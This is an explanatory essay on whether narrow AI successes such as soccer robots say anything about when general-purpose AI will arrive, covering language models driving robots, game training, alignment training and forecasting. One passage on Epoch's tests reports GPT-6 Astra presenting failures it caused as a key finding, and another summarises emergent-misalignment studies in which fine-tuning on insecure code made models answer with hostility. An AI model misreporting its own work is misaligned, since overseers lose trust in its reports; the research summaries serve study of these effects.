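OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and within weeks people were using it to move robot arms without a separate robot policy. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), reports a test in which Astra put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 tries but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. Astra chose where the gripper should go, and inverse kinematics software calculated the joint angles.

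*Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026) reports a broader set of simulated tests by the robot company Galbot. On ten tasks that mostly involved picking up a named object and putting it somewhere, Astra succeeded in 49 of 50 tries by itself, while Physical Intelligence's π0.5 succeeded in 18. On ten harder tasks for two arms, such as folding clothes and building a tower, Astra succeeded in 13 of 50 tries by itself. It succeeded in 24 when it could accept or correct movements proposed by a version of π0.5 that had trained on those tasks, and it left about 86 per cent of the proposed movements unchanged.

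The team also used household tasks for an arm on a wheeled base. π0.5 had trained on some of these tasks and not on others, and each group had 25 tries:

| Tasks | π0.5 alone | Astra alone | Astra reviewing π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, in π0.5's training | 13 | 7 | 13 |
| Several steps, in π0.5's training | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Several steps, not in π0.5's training | 1 | 14 | 9 |
| **Total out of 75** | **17** | **25** | **29** |

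π0.5 was better than Astra at simple tasks it had practised and nearly useless at unfamiliar combinations of steps, where Astra did best without it. Chance could explain the difference between 25 and 29 successes in total, but hardly the difference between 1 and 14. The rows contain different tasks, so Astra's higher score in the third row doesn't mean that it found unfamiliar tasks easier.

Astra did worst at movements that need constant adjustment. When keeping a cylinder turning in a robot hand, it matched the target rotation 0.5 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for a policy trained with reinforcement learning for that one task. To make a simulated G1 walk, Astra had to describe each half-second of movement with 1,625 numbers, which a pretrained controller tried to follow. None of its five attempts reached the goal, while a specialised network finished the same course in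 13 seconds. In Astra's last attempt, the robot stayed upright for 30 seconds and moved 3.8 metres. The simulator paused 250 times during that attempt while Astra computed its next movements, for an average of 40 seconds each time and nearly three hours in total.

Step limits can hide some of Astra's ability. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports large gains on some tasks when Astra had more steps, because it can detect a failed action and try something else.

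Newer models have improved on these results. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (量子位, 2026) reports tests by the company XDOF on real two-armed robots, with 16 tasks and 30 tries at each. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6 per cent of tries on average, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached 41.2 per cent two months later. The newer model also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier tries. According to *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (Playground, 2026), language models held the top two places in an index of robot-control benchmarks by late November, ahead of every model designed for robots.

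Whether language models outperform specialised robot policies depends on the tasks tested. In a simulated contest that 新智元 describes in *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, four leading language models beat specialised policies at following instructions and spatial understanding. But all four lost to one specialised policy at general handling, which included opening doors and pouring.

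### The humanoid test and whether the results conflict

In November 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested language models on a simulated G1 with three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes ten household and light industrial tasks, which the models carried out by writing and running code. Each model practised each task five times and could keep only the notes and programs it had written. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with a different room, lighting, layout and details, such as another melody to play. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 scenes, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

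GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at playing the toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. Like every other model, it also walked the robot to its goal in every navigation scene without moving a package. These four tasks account for 40 of its 61 successes. In 90 tries at loading a dishwasher, the models together got only five dishes into the rack. No model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

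At first sight this contradicts Berman and colleagues, who found in July that no model could get the same kind of robot to its feet. Artificial Analysis describes its models as "directly controlling a humanoid", but they probably did not have to balance it. Even the weakest models walked it without a failure, whereas two months earlier GPT-6 Astra could not produce a usable walk for the Galbot team. A ready-made walking controller that the models' programs could call would explain both results. The tests line up once they are sorted by what the language model had to supply:

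| Test | Supplied by the language model | Supplied by something else | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berman and colleagues, G1 getting up | Joint commands, a program or a training set-up | Nothing that could already stand | Never succeeded |
| Berman and colleagues, Go2 navigation | Speed and direction | Pretrained walking controller | 54 points out of 100 for the best model |
| Ilie and colleagues, robot dog | Programs | The robot's own walking software | Five preparatory tasks in about 12 minutes, no controlled fetching |
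| Galbot team, single arm | Gripper positions | Inverse kinematics | 49 of 50 |
| Galbot team, G1 walking | Detailed movements of the whole body | Controller that follows them | 0 of 5 |
| Artificial Analysis, G1 tasks | Programs | Probably a walking controller | 61 of 100 for the best model |

The two tests of gripper control are harder to reconcile, because Berman and colleagues' best model scored 5.5 per cent and Astra scored 98. Astra is newer, and XDOF's results suggest that this matters a great deal. But the tasks also differed, and the effect of the cursor shows that a small change in the tools can greatly affect the score.

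### Isola's case for robots as tools

Phillip Isola, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks a language model could soon use a robot the way it already uses a calculator or a web browser. Today engineers usually fit each type of robot with its own model, which is slow work. In *Robot-Use Agents*, Isola (2026) says that because a language model runs in a data centre, robots could gain new abilities without new sensors, motors or chips, as long as their software lets the model read the sensors and send commands. He accepts that robots controlled this way still perform far worse than dedicated systems, but argues that abilities could spread to many kinds of machine much faster than before.

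Isola cites three objections from other researchers: language models respond too slowly for the physical world, have poor spatial intelligence, and don't understand causes and physics well enough. He attributes the second to Fei-Fei Li and the third to Yann LeCun. He thinks newer models are starting to overcome all three problems.

The evidence favours him most on spatial intelligence. In the Galbot team's tests, Astra followed written directions through unfamiliar simulated buildings in 46 of 50 tries, using a single camera and no map. The best specialised navigation system succeeded in 36. Searching for an object without directions was harder, and Astra often took long detours.

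The record on physics is mixed. In the contest that 新智元 reports, a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it too awkwardly to lift it properly. It succeeded once somebody told it to grip the handles. Like the people in Gick and Holyoak's experiment, it needed only a hint. But a household robot would need many such hints, and Astra's failure to keep a cylinder turning seems to come from poor finger coordination, which a hint would not fix.

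The strongest objection to controlling robots with language models is still their speed. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, told Williams that Astra reacts too slowly to sudden changes and is far too large to run on board a robot. Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich thinks a single large model could eventually do both the reasoning and the movement. Until one can, language models will need a faster system to handle movement. B-Human's soccer robots already divide the work in a similar way, with hand-written code choosing the pass and a learned policy making the kick. A language model could choose the pass instead, without learning to kick, if it could decide before the ball moved out of reach.

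### Games that improve mathematics

Connecting a language model to a robot does not change the model. Researchers can also train a general model further on one narrow task. This is similar to training a soccer policy, except that the general model has already learned a great deal before the narrow training starts.

In *SPIRAL* (2025), Liu, Guertler and colleagues took Qwen3-4B, a small language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and had it play Kuhn poker against itself. The game uses three cards, a jack, a queen and a king. Each player pays one chip, receives one card and may bet one more chip. If the opponent bets, there are three chips in the middle and it costs one to stay in. A player who would win with probability $p$ can expect to gain

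$$3p - (1-p) = 4p - 1$$

compared with giving up, so staying in pays whenever the chance of winning is more than one in four. The model wrote out its reasoning before each move, and its reward depended on the outcome of the game.

Although this training contained no mathematics problems, the model's results improved by 8.6 per cent on mathematics tests and 8.4 per cent on tests of general reasoning, more than when the researchers trained it to copy 25,000 games by an expert player. Liu and colleagues found that the model used some of the same methods in poker and in mathematics, such as working through possible cases one at a time and calculating expected values.

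Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) reported a similar result with pictures in *Play to Generalize*. They trained a model with seven billion weights on simple games, including a version of Snake, in which the player steers a growing snake around a grid. Its scores on mathematics problems with diagrams rose by about three percentage points on average, although the game training included no equations or worked solutions.

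These gains are far transfer, which children's chess lessons hardly produced in the better-designed studies. One likely reason is that the language models handle both tasks by writing out an argument, so training that improves the argument helps with both. Thorndike and Woodworth would have called the written argument a shared element. The OP3's soccer network has no such general-purpose step between its inputs and the robot's joints.

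It is less clear that the games taught the models anything new. *Spurious Rewards* (2025) reports that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a related model, with random rewards raised its score on a standard mathematics test by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Models from other families gained little or nothing from random rewards. The Qwen model had evidently learned useful methods in its earlier training, and almost any further training made it use them more often.

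Both game experiments started with Qwen models, so some of their gains may have the same cause. A later version of *SPIRAL* also reports improvements in Meta's Llama models, so that cause probably doesn't explain all of the gains. Whether a game teaches a skill or brings out an existing one makes little difference to a user, but it matters for predicting what training on games can achieve, because a game can only bring out skills that the model learned in earlier training.

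### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

Narrow training can also have unwanted effects on unrelated tasks. For *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for ordinary help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model never did. On a wider set, the rate was about 6 per cent.

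The researchers then kept the assistant's code the same but changed the users' requests to ask for insecure code for a computer security class, and this time the broad misbehaviour did not appear. The model was therefore affected by what the code implied about the assistant that wrote it.

A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose a language model can write in the voice of a malicious assistant or an honest one, and at first gives the malicious voice odds of 1 to 999. A malicious assistant slips in a security hole half the time, and an honest one does so by mistake 1 per cent of the time. Each insecure example then multiplies the odds by 50:

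$$\frac{1}{999} \times 50 \times 50 \approx 2.5$$

After two examples, the malicious voice is already more likely than the honest one. If the user asked for insecure code, both voices would supply it equally often, so each example would leave the odds unchanged. Real training follows this calculation much less neatly, since even 6,000 examples left most of GPT-4o's answers harmless.

Other groups have reproduced the effect. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. Each kind of advice produced broad misbehaviour, in up to 40 per cent of answers, and the effect appeared in three families of models, and in a model with only half a billion weights. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI's researchers traced the effect largely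 to a pattern of activity inside the network that is also strong when the model processes the words of morally dubious characters. The model behaved worse when they strengthened this pattern and better when they weakened it. Training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour undid most of the damage.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues later produced a model that gave bad advice only about medicine, but to do so they had to add a penalty for changing its answers on other subjects. Without the penalty, the model became worse in general. In a network that already represents something like character, this broad change fitted the examples with a smaller adjustment to the weights than a change limited to medicine.

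### Training models to behave well

Training on good examples might be expected to affect a model's behavior on other tasks as easily as training on bad ones does. Developers rely on this, with mixed results, in *alignment training*, which is meant to make a model act as its makers intend in situations they can't list in advance.

Kutasov and colleagues tested several kinds of alignment training on older Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026). In one experiment, they trained a model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas. Its misbehaviour fell to about zero in a test where it faced fictional dilemmas of its own, although giving advice is a different task from resisting temptation. Training on stories about AIs that behave well also helped, as did documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow. The least useful training used cases like those in the test. It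 improved the model's test score, but separate audits found no improvement, much as CoinRun networks that had memorised their levels failed on new ones.

In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside the company's models, was more pessimistic. He wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

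Lindsey's assessment is compatible with the experiments with insecure code, partly because people judge good and bad behaviour by different standards. A model that turns hostile in one answer out of five has changed alarmingly, but people would call alignment training a failure if it improved only one answer in five. The same partial spread can therefore look broad when the behaviour is bad and narrow when it is good.

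The effect of narrow training depends heavily on the starting network, because training changes a network in whatever way most easily fits the examples or raises the reward. The OP3's networks began with random settings, so they had no habits of reasoning or general knowledge for soccer practice to strengthen. A language model has both, and sometimes the easiest way for it to get better at poker or at writing bad code is to change something it also uses for other tasks. At other times the easiest change is a narrow one, as when Kutasov and colleagues trained directly on cases like their test. So far, researchers can seldom predict which kind of change will occur. The OP3's narrowness is therefore poor evidence of what soccer practice would do to a network that could already read, reason and recognise a chair. To find out, researchers would have to train such a network on soccer and test it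 on something else.

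## Whether soccer robots tell us when general-purpose AI will arrive

Written out step by step, the sceptics' argument from soccer robots has four premises:

1. Soccer robots master a task without gaining ability at others.
2. Progress in AI consists mostly of systems like these.
3. Adding up narrow successes does not produce general ability.
4. Nobody knows how to supply what is missing.

Sceptics conclude that general-purpose AI is far off.

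The first premise is true of today's soccer robots. But people trained the robots' networks only for soccer, and the robots may be narrow because of that choice. To draw a conclusion about AI as a whole, a sceptic also has to show that most progress in AI is similarly narrow.

### Whether progress is still mostly narrow

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and co-founder of the robot company iRobot, wrote in a 2017 essay for MIT Technology Review, *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, that each new kind of problem required special code, special training data and its own learning structure. This was largely fair at the time. AlphaZero, which appeared later that year, still needed a separate network for each game.

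The leading AI systems are no longer limited to one task. A single trained model, GPT-6 Astra, learned the unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games, scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath and scored 100 per cent on the hacking test ExploitBench, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. It was weaker at operating a computer, where OpenAI reports a score of 72.6 per cent on one test.

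Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, tried Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a deliberately odd mixture of jobs. Asked to turn a small USB keyboard into a games console, the model read the code of the programs that control it, worked out how to light the keys and wrote six games. Asked to start a business, it screened 22 ideas and drafted a plan for a service that would tell equipment sellers which public works were coming up, based on agendas from 201 local governments. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed by the plan if it had come from his own students, but he did not test whether the model could run the business. He chose the tasks and judged the results himself, so this is not a controlled test. However, he could find no public instructions for reprogramming the keyboard, and the jobs have little in common.

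A forecast of when general-purpose AI will arrive should depend on what the most general systems can do, because its arrival would require only one general system. Most AI systems in use may still be narrow, but counting them doesn't help with the forecast.

### How reliable the general models are

A sceptic can reply that these models are broad but unreliable, and that a system that fails at things almost anyone can do doesn't deserve to be called general. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested this with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants. Each model answered every question six times, and the strictest score estimates how often it would get all four variants right on four tries each:

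$$R = \prod_{j=1}^{4} \frac{\binom{c_j}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}$$

Here $c_j$ is the number of correct answers, out of six, to question $j$. If a model answers three questions correctly every time and makes one mistake on the fourth, the last fraction is 5/15, so a single error in 24 answers cuts the score for the whole group to a third. These are some of the results, in per cent:

| Model | Right on one try | Right on all 16 tries | All 16, mathematics and rules | All 16, vision |
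|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 92.4 | 98.3 | 90.2 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 85.8 | 97.5 | 77.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 73.7 | 83.3 | 62.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 63.0 | 75.2 | 51.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7 | 49.7 | 70.8 | 30.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7 | 18.6 | 46.5 | 4.1 |

Opus 5.5 was less than 7 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try but 29 points behind when every answer had to be right. Consistency matters for work that nobody checks, because a model that is usually right can still fail somewhere in a long series of easy steps.

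Four people tried one question from each group, without calculators or copying and pasting, and were right 90.8 per cent of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra's single-try score is higher, even though the selection of questions favoured people. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some model had failed, and only groups in which at least three of the four people had solved the first question.

The models also failed differently from a soccer robot's policy, which would fail every time it was asked to count mugs. A model that failed one question was only slightly more likely to fail close variants of it, so it usually had the ability but used it inconsistently.

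Epoch AI runs a harder test, in which models do the work of its own staff, such as planning research and designing graphics, and are graded by the standards it applies to employees. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task.

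Some of the mistakes were failures of judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of other models' responses so low that 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style to copy but still produced a cluttered chart. The models did better at clearly defined tasks. Hong and colleagues removed the task of making a basic chart from the test because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

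In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models in the next round met the employee standard either. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Ordinary benchmarks therefore failed to show the large difference in how well the models do office work. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempts, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

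These results are good evidence that current models can't yet replace a researcher at Epoch. They don't support the claim that progress in AI is mostly narrow, because a model that meets most of the requirements for several kinds of office work is general but not yet good enough. Forecasts for such a model should also differ from those for a soccer policy, because a model that meets 65 or 82 per cent of the requirements may need better judgement and fewer mistakes, while a soccer policy would need training from scratch to do office work.

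### The monkey and the moon

The idea that narrow successes don't add up to general ability is an old one. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI since the 1960s, attacked what Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had called the *first-step fallacy*. This is the belief that AI researchers are moving along a continuum that ends in real intelligence, so any improvement to a program, however small, counts as progress. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree had made progress towards a moon landing.

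In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) describes four fallacies that she thinks make AI researchers overconfident. The first is to assume that the whole field has moved closer to general AI when a machine does something impressive in one area. Her examples of systems described as first steps toward general AI are the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3.

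Mitchell could be right even if systems differ in how general they are, because not every improvement makes a system more general. A monkey that climbs a tree gets slightly nearer to the moon, but it can climb no further than the top of the tree. Similarly, a soccer team can raise its robots' scoring rate from 60 to 90 per cent without making them any more able to load a dishwasher.

The first-step fallacy is a problem mainly for people who think soccer robots show that general-purpose AI is close. If winning at soccer isn't a step towards general-purpose AI, a win gives no reason to expect it soon. A win also gives no reason to expect it late, since other researchers may be making progress towards it by a different approach.

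Defenders of broad pretraining can say that they are already doing this. They train one network on text and pictures about almost everything, so the same weights have to serve every subject, rather than building a translator, a chess program and a tutor and joining them together. Training on a thousand varied tasks may teach a network something that applies to a new task, where a thousand separate specialists would be no help if none of them covered it. The many-task robots and the language models described earlier give some evidence of this, though it is often hard to tell how new the test tasks were.

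In 2021, Mitchell counted training on prediction among the ideas then raising hopes, and wrote that researchers still disagreed about whether larger networks and more data would be enough or something more fundamental was missing. With hindsight, GPT-3 doesn't belong beside Deep Blue on her list. Later language models, which use the same kind of broad pretraining plus much additional training, can do far more kinds of work, while Deep Blue's methods led mainly to better chess programs.

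In 2021, the range of tasks a system could attempt without being rebuilt was a better clue to when general-purpose AI would arrive than how impressive the system was. GPT-3 could attempt a translation, a poem or a sum, though usually with mediocre results. Deep Blue played chess superbly but could attempt nothing else.

Narrow systems can also become more useful together when a general system can choose among them. For example, a language model can steer a robot dog using the dog's walking software, so it doesn't need to learn to walk. The claim that narrow successes don't combine into general ability is right about separate systems and partly right about specialized systems that a general model can use as tools, but it doesn't apply to one network trained on everything.

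### Whether anybody knows what is missing

Mitchell identifies common sense as what AI lacks. By her account, it includes the basic knowledge that infants have of space, time, causes, objects and other people, as well as the ability to form abstract ideas and draw analogies with past experience. She wrote that no one yet knew how to build these into a machine. Brooks wrote in 2017 that "we have no real idea yet how to build" a general AI.

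Brooks pointed out that a program of the time could label a photo "people playing Frisbee in a park" but couldn't answer questions such as what shape a Frisbee is, whether a person can eat one or whether a three-month-old baby can play. Today's language models answer such questions easily. Nobody programmed in the facts about Frisbees and babies, and researchers can't fully explain how the networks store them.

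Developers can therefore supply a missing ability without understanding it. Mitchell herself quotes two computer scientists, Terry Winograd in 1977 and Eric Horvitz forty years later, who compared AI research to alchemy, in which people mixed substances and watched what happened. Alchemists sometimes made useful things, but without a theory they couldn't predict which mixture would work next. AI developers have similar difficulty predicting when the remaining gaps will close, including those in lasting memory, judgement in open-ended work and skill with physical objects.

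Critics have also misjudged what machines lacked. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, mocked Dreyfus for arguing that an arm controlled by a digital computer could not be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong. Papert was hostile to Dreyfus, so his account may be unfair, but engineers did turn out to be able to solve this kind of speed problem. The kicking policies in earlier sections send a robot new commands dozens of times a second.

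In a later post, *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, Brooks extended his scepticism to language models, writing that they "cannot reason at all" and that people who think otherwise will badly misjudge how well the technology will work. The recent achievements that Kelly and colleagues mention include AI-assisted, computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. Whether or not this counts as reasoning, anyone who relied on Brooks's statement would have greatly underestimated what language models could do in mathematics.

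Brooks's argument about rare events has lasted better. He points out that open settings such as roads produce endless rare events, from tumbleweed to sheets of polystyrene foam, and that drivers cope with abilities unrelated to driving. A machine without those abilities has to be trained for each event. Brooks therefore advises companies to limit where they use AI. A soccer pitch is already limited in this way, with a known ball, marked lines and fixed rules, so even excellent play there would be little evidence of how a robot would cope on a street.

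Even if nobody knows how to supply what is missing, it doesn't follow that general-purpose AI is far off, because people who don't know what a problem requires also don't know how long it will take to solve. *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (Brooks, 2015) gives an example. Backpropagation, the method for adjusting a network's weights, took thirty years to develop into deep learning, and along the way many researchers were sure it had no future. They were wrong, though Brooks adds that it would not have been surprising if they had been right. Not knowing what is required is therefore a reason to give a wide range of dates, including early ones.

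### Crediting a robot with a player's abilities

People who draw the opposite conclusion from soccer robots often confuse performance with competence, a mistake that Brooks describes. *Performance* is how well a system does a particular task, and *competence* is the wider ability we would expect of a person who did the task that well. If a stranger in a foreign city gives us clear directions, we reasonably assume she can also tell us how to pay on the bus. Brooks thinks people make the same assumption about machines, usually without noticing.

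Someone who watches a child dribble round an opponent and score can safely assume that the child can also throw the ball, carry it home, stop when a toddler runs onto the pitch and understand a request to let someone else have a turn. The assumption is safe because the player is a human child, and almost all children who can dribble can do these things, not because dribbling itself requires them. The same assumption isn't safe for a soccer robot, because in robots the ability to score goals doesn't come with the ability to understand requests.

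Brooks compares people who make this mistake to someone who sees more efficient car engines and concludes that faster-than-light travel is coming soon. His main example is chess. Programs had long played better than any person, but they couldn't explain in general terms why a kind of move was good, or teach the game except by acting as an opponent. He argued that making them stronger brought them no closer to a person's competence at chess.

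The words used to describe programs make the mistake easier. Mitchell borrows the term *wishful mnemonic* from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who complained in 1976 that programmers gave parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND". He suggested that they call such a part "G0034" and see whether they could convince anyone that it understood something. A summary of a talk by Mitchell in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021) gives the example of saying that a program "reads" when it extracts information from a text. Soccer has many such words. A robot "defends" if that means it moves between the ball and its goal, but a human defender also knows what a goal is and why the team wants to prevent one.

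People can also make this mistake in reverse. A person who couldn't count six mugs in a photograph would be unlikely to prove a theorem, so people may assume that a model that miscounts them is stupid in general. One of Kelly and colleagues' criteria for choosing their questions, which they call "shock value", was that a failure should look absurd beside the model's other abilities. The models that sometimes fail these questions can also do advanced mathematics, so a silly mistake isn't the sign of general inability that it would be in a person.

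The gap between performance and competence can narrow. Brooks was right in 2017 that a program could label a Frisbee photo without being able to discuss Frisbees. Language models can now do both, but his example still fits soccer policies. The only way to find out whether a system's skill extends to related tasks is to test it on them.

### Moravec's paradox and physical work

Robots might remain clumsy for a long time. Whether that should delay a forecast for general-purpose AI depends on how thinking and moving are related, and on whether the definition of general-purpose AI includes physical work.

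The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that it is "comparatively easy to make computers exhibit adult level performance on intelligence tests", but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. He explained this observation, now known as *Moravec's paradox*, by evolution. Our ancestors spent about a billion years getting better at sensing and moving, while deliberate reasoning is recent and less developed. We are so good at seeing and walking that they feel effortless, and we wrongly conclude that they are simple.

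Kelly and colleagues found a similar pattern within their test, which involved no physical movement. Across 19 types of question, the ones people found easier tended to be harder for the models, with a correlation of −0.64. People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the easiest tasks for people and among the hardest for the models. Errors of visual perception made up 73 per cent of the models' wrong answers, and more time to reason hardly helped with them. When the researchers reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, its strict score fell by 42 points in mathematics and rule-following but only 3 points in vision.

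Using only questions that some model got wrong may have exaggerated this pattern. The paradox also describes machines so far and need not hold for future ones. Language models could learn from a vast supply of existing text, whereas people have to record most robot movements or build simulators where robots can practise them. If a shortage of data is the main cause of the paradox, robots could improve quickly once companies collect enough.

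In *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, Schaal (2025) used the paradox to estimate which American jobs AI is most likely to affect. He scored 19,000 work tasks on features such as how much unwritten knowledge they require and how much data exists about them. Jobs in management and science scored highest for exposure, and those in construction, farming and maintenance scored lowest. The scores rest on the theory and don't measure actual automation. If they are right, AI could take over much office work while robots still struggle on building sites.

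In such a world, general-purpose AI would have arrived under some definitions and not under others. Mollick defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer, and he considers Fable 5.2 "almost" there. Hendrycks and colleagues' score leaves out movement and touch. Under either definition, a robot that falls over counts for nothing. A definition that includes every job a person can do requires both kinds of ability, so the arrival date is the later of two:

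$$T_{\text{all work}} = \max(T_{\text{cognitive}},\; T_{\text{physical}})$$

For example, if cognitive ability hypothetically took 5 more years and physical ability took 15, AI would meet the first definition in 5 years and the second in 15. Faster progress in robotics would bring only the second date forward. The dates may not be independent, though, because AI that can do research could also help design and program better robots.

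If thinking depended on having a body, robots' poor physical skills would matter even for a purely cognitive definition of general-purpose AI. Mitchell calls the view that intelligence is all in the brain a fallacy. She cites research on *embodied cognition*, according to which people build abstract ideas out of physical experience. Part of the evidence comes from everyday metaphors, such as "grasping" an idea. On this view, a system that has never pushed or dropped anything might always lack part of what people understand.

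The models' trouble with positions and directions in pictures partly fits this view, but they are improving without bodies. Between Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2, the strict score rose from 33 to 74 per cent for spatial questions and from 31 to 62 per cent for vision. Language models also learn from text written by people with bodies, so they may gain some of the benefits of physical experience second-hand. The evidence so far suggests that AI can learn at least a good part of what a body teaches about space and objects without having one.

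### Many services instead of one system

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler questioned the sceptical argument's assumption that what matters is the arrival of a single general system. He expects AI to develop as a growing collection of services, each doing a limited job such as translating, designing a part or checking a program. Together, these services could do almost any work people want done without any single system needing to be general, and AI could automate much of the research that produces new ones.

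If Drexler is right, specialised AI could transform an economy even if general-purpose AI in the usual sense never arrived. Narrow successes could add up to general ability, but that ability would belong to the whole system of services, including the process that creates new ones as people need them. Similarly, AlphaZero's learning method was more general than any network it produced.

How well this approach works depends on how much effort each new service takes to build. Robot soccer is a discouraging case, because people still have to design the rewards and training for most new skills. If language models could do that reliably and with little human effort, a collection of narrow robots could do many jobs. But Drexler's services would then be harder to tell apart from a general system, because a general model would do much of the work of creating them.

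### What should move a forecast

Bayes' theorem gives a way to calculate how much any piece of evidence should change a forecast. Call arrival within ten years "early" and anything after that "late". Then

$$\frac{P(\text{early} \mid E)}{P(\text{late} \mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{early})}{P(\text{late})} \times \frac{P(E \mid \text{early})}{P(E \mid \text{late})}$$

The last fraction compares how likely the evidence $E$ would be if general-purpose AI were coming early with how likely $E$ would be if it were coming late. If $E$ is about equally likely in both cases, the fraction is close to 1 and the forecast hardly changes, however impressive the evidence looks.

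Suppose a forecaster starts with a 40 per cent chance of early arrival and considers three things that might be true in three years' time. All the numbers are invented:

| Possible evidence | Chance if early | Chance if late | Ratio | New chance of early arrival if true | If false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots beat a good amateur soccer team | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.2 | 44% | 35% |
| The best soccer robots can do nothing but play soccer | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 39% | 77% |
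| One AI system quickly learns many kinds of unfamiliar work | 0.60 | 0.15 | 4 | 73% | 24% |

The soccer victory raises the chance that general-purpose AI will arrive early from 40 to 44 per cent. The increase is small because better motors, cheaper robots and more accurate simulators could bring about the victory whether or not anybody was close to general-purpose AI. The victory is still slightly more likely if general-purpose AI is close, because rapid progress in AI would probably help soccer teams too.

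The fact sceptics most like to cite, that soccer robots can do nothing else, lowers the forecast by only one point. We should expect it almost regardless of when general-purpose AI will arrive, because RoboCup teams want to win matches and gain nothing from a robot that can also cook. If the best soccer robot could also cook, clean and follow conversations, that would be strong evidence of early arrival, because such a robot would be very unlikely if general-purpose AI were far off.

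Learning many kinds of unfamiliar work changes the forecast much more, because it is close to what general-purpose AI would have to do. A forecaster who thinks such learning would be common even if general-purpose AI came late should choose a ratio nearer 1. Much of the disagreement between sceptics and optimists is about this ratio, and they could debate it more usefully if they stated their numbers.

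Forecasters can also easily count related evidence more than once. If robots passed five soccer milestones and a forecaster multiplied the odds by 1.2 for each, the chance of early arrival would rise from 40 to 62 per cent. This would be right only if each milestone gave separate information. If one better robot or training method led to all five, as may happen, the later ones would add very little. Dreyfus's objection to counting every small improvement as progress is also a reason to raise the odds by less.

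GPT-6 Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 is an example of the third kind of evidence, performance on unfamiliar tasks, though it covers only puzzle games. If developers could achieve such a result by training on similar puzzles, the chance of seeing it if general-purpose AI arrives late might be 0.40 instead of 0.15. The likelihood ratio would then fall from 4 to 1.5, and the forecast would rise only to 50 per cent. Forecasters would therefore learn more from a model's first attempt at a job its developers could not have prepared it for.

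## How forecasts tied to particular tasks have turned out

Some predictions about robots and AI named both a task and a date, so we can compare them with what happened. It also matters whether one system did several of the tasks or engineers built a separate one for each.

### Why RoboCup chose 2050

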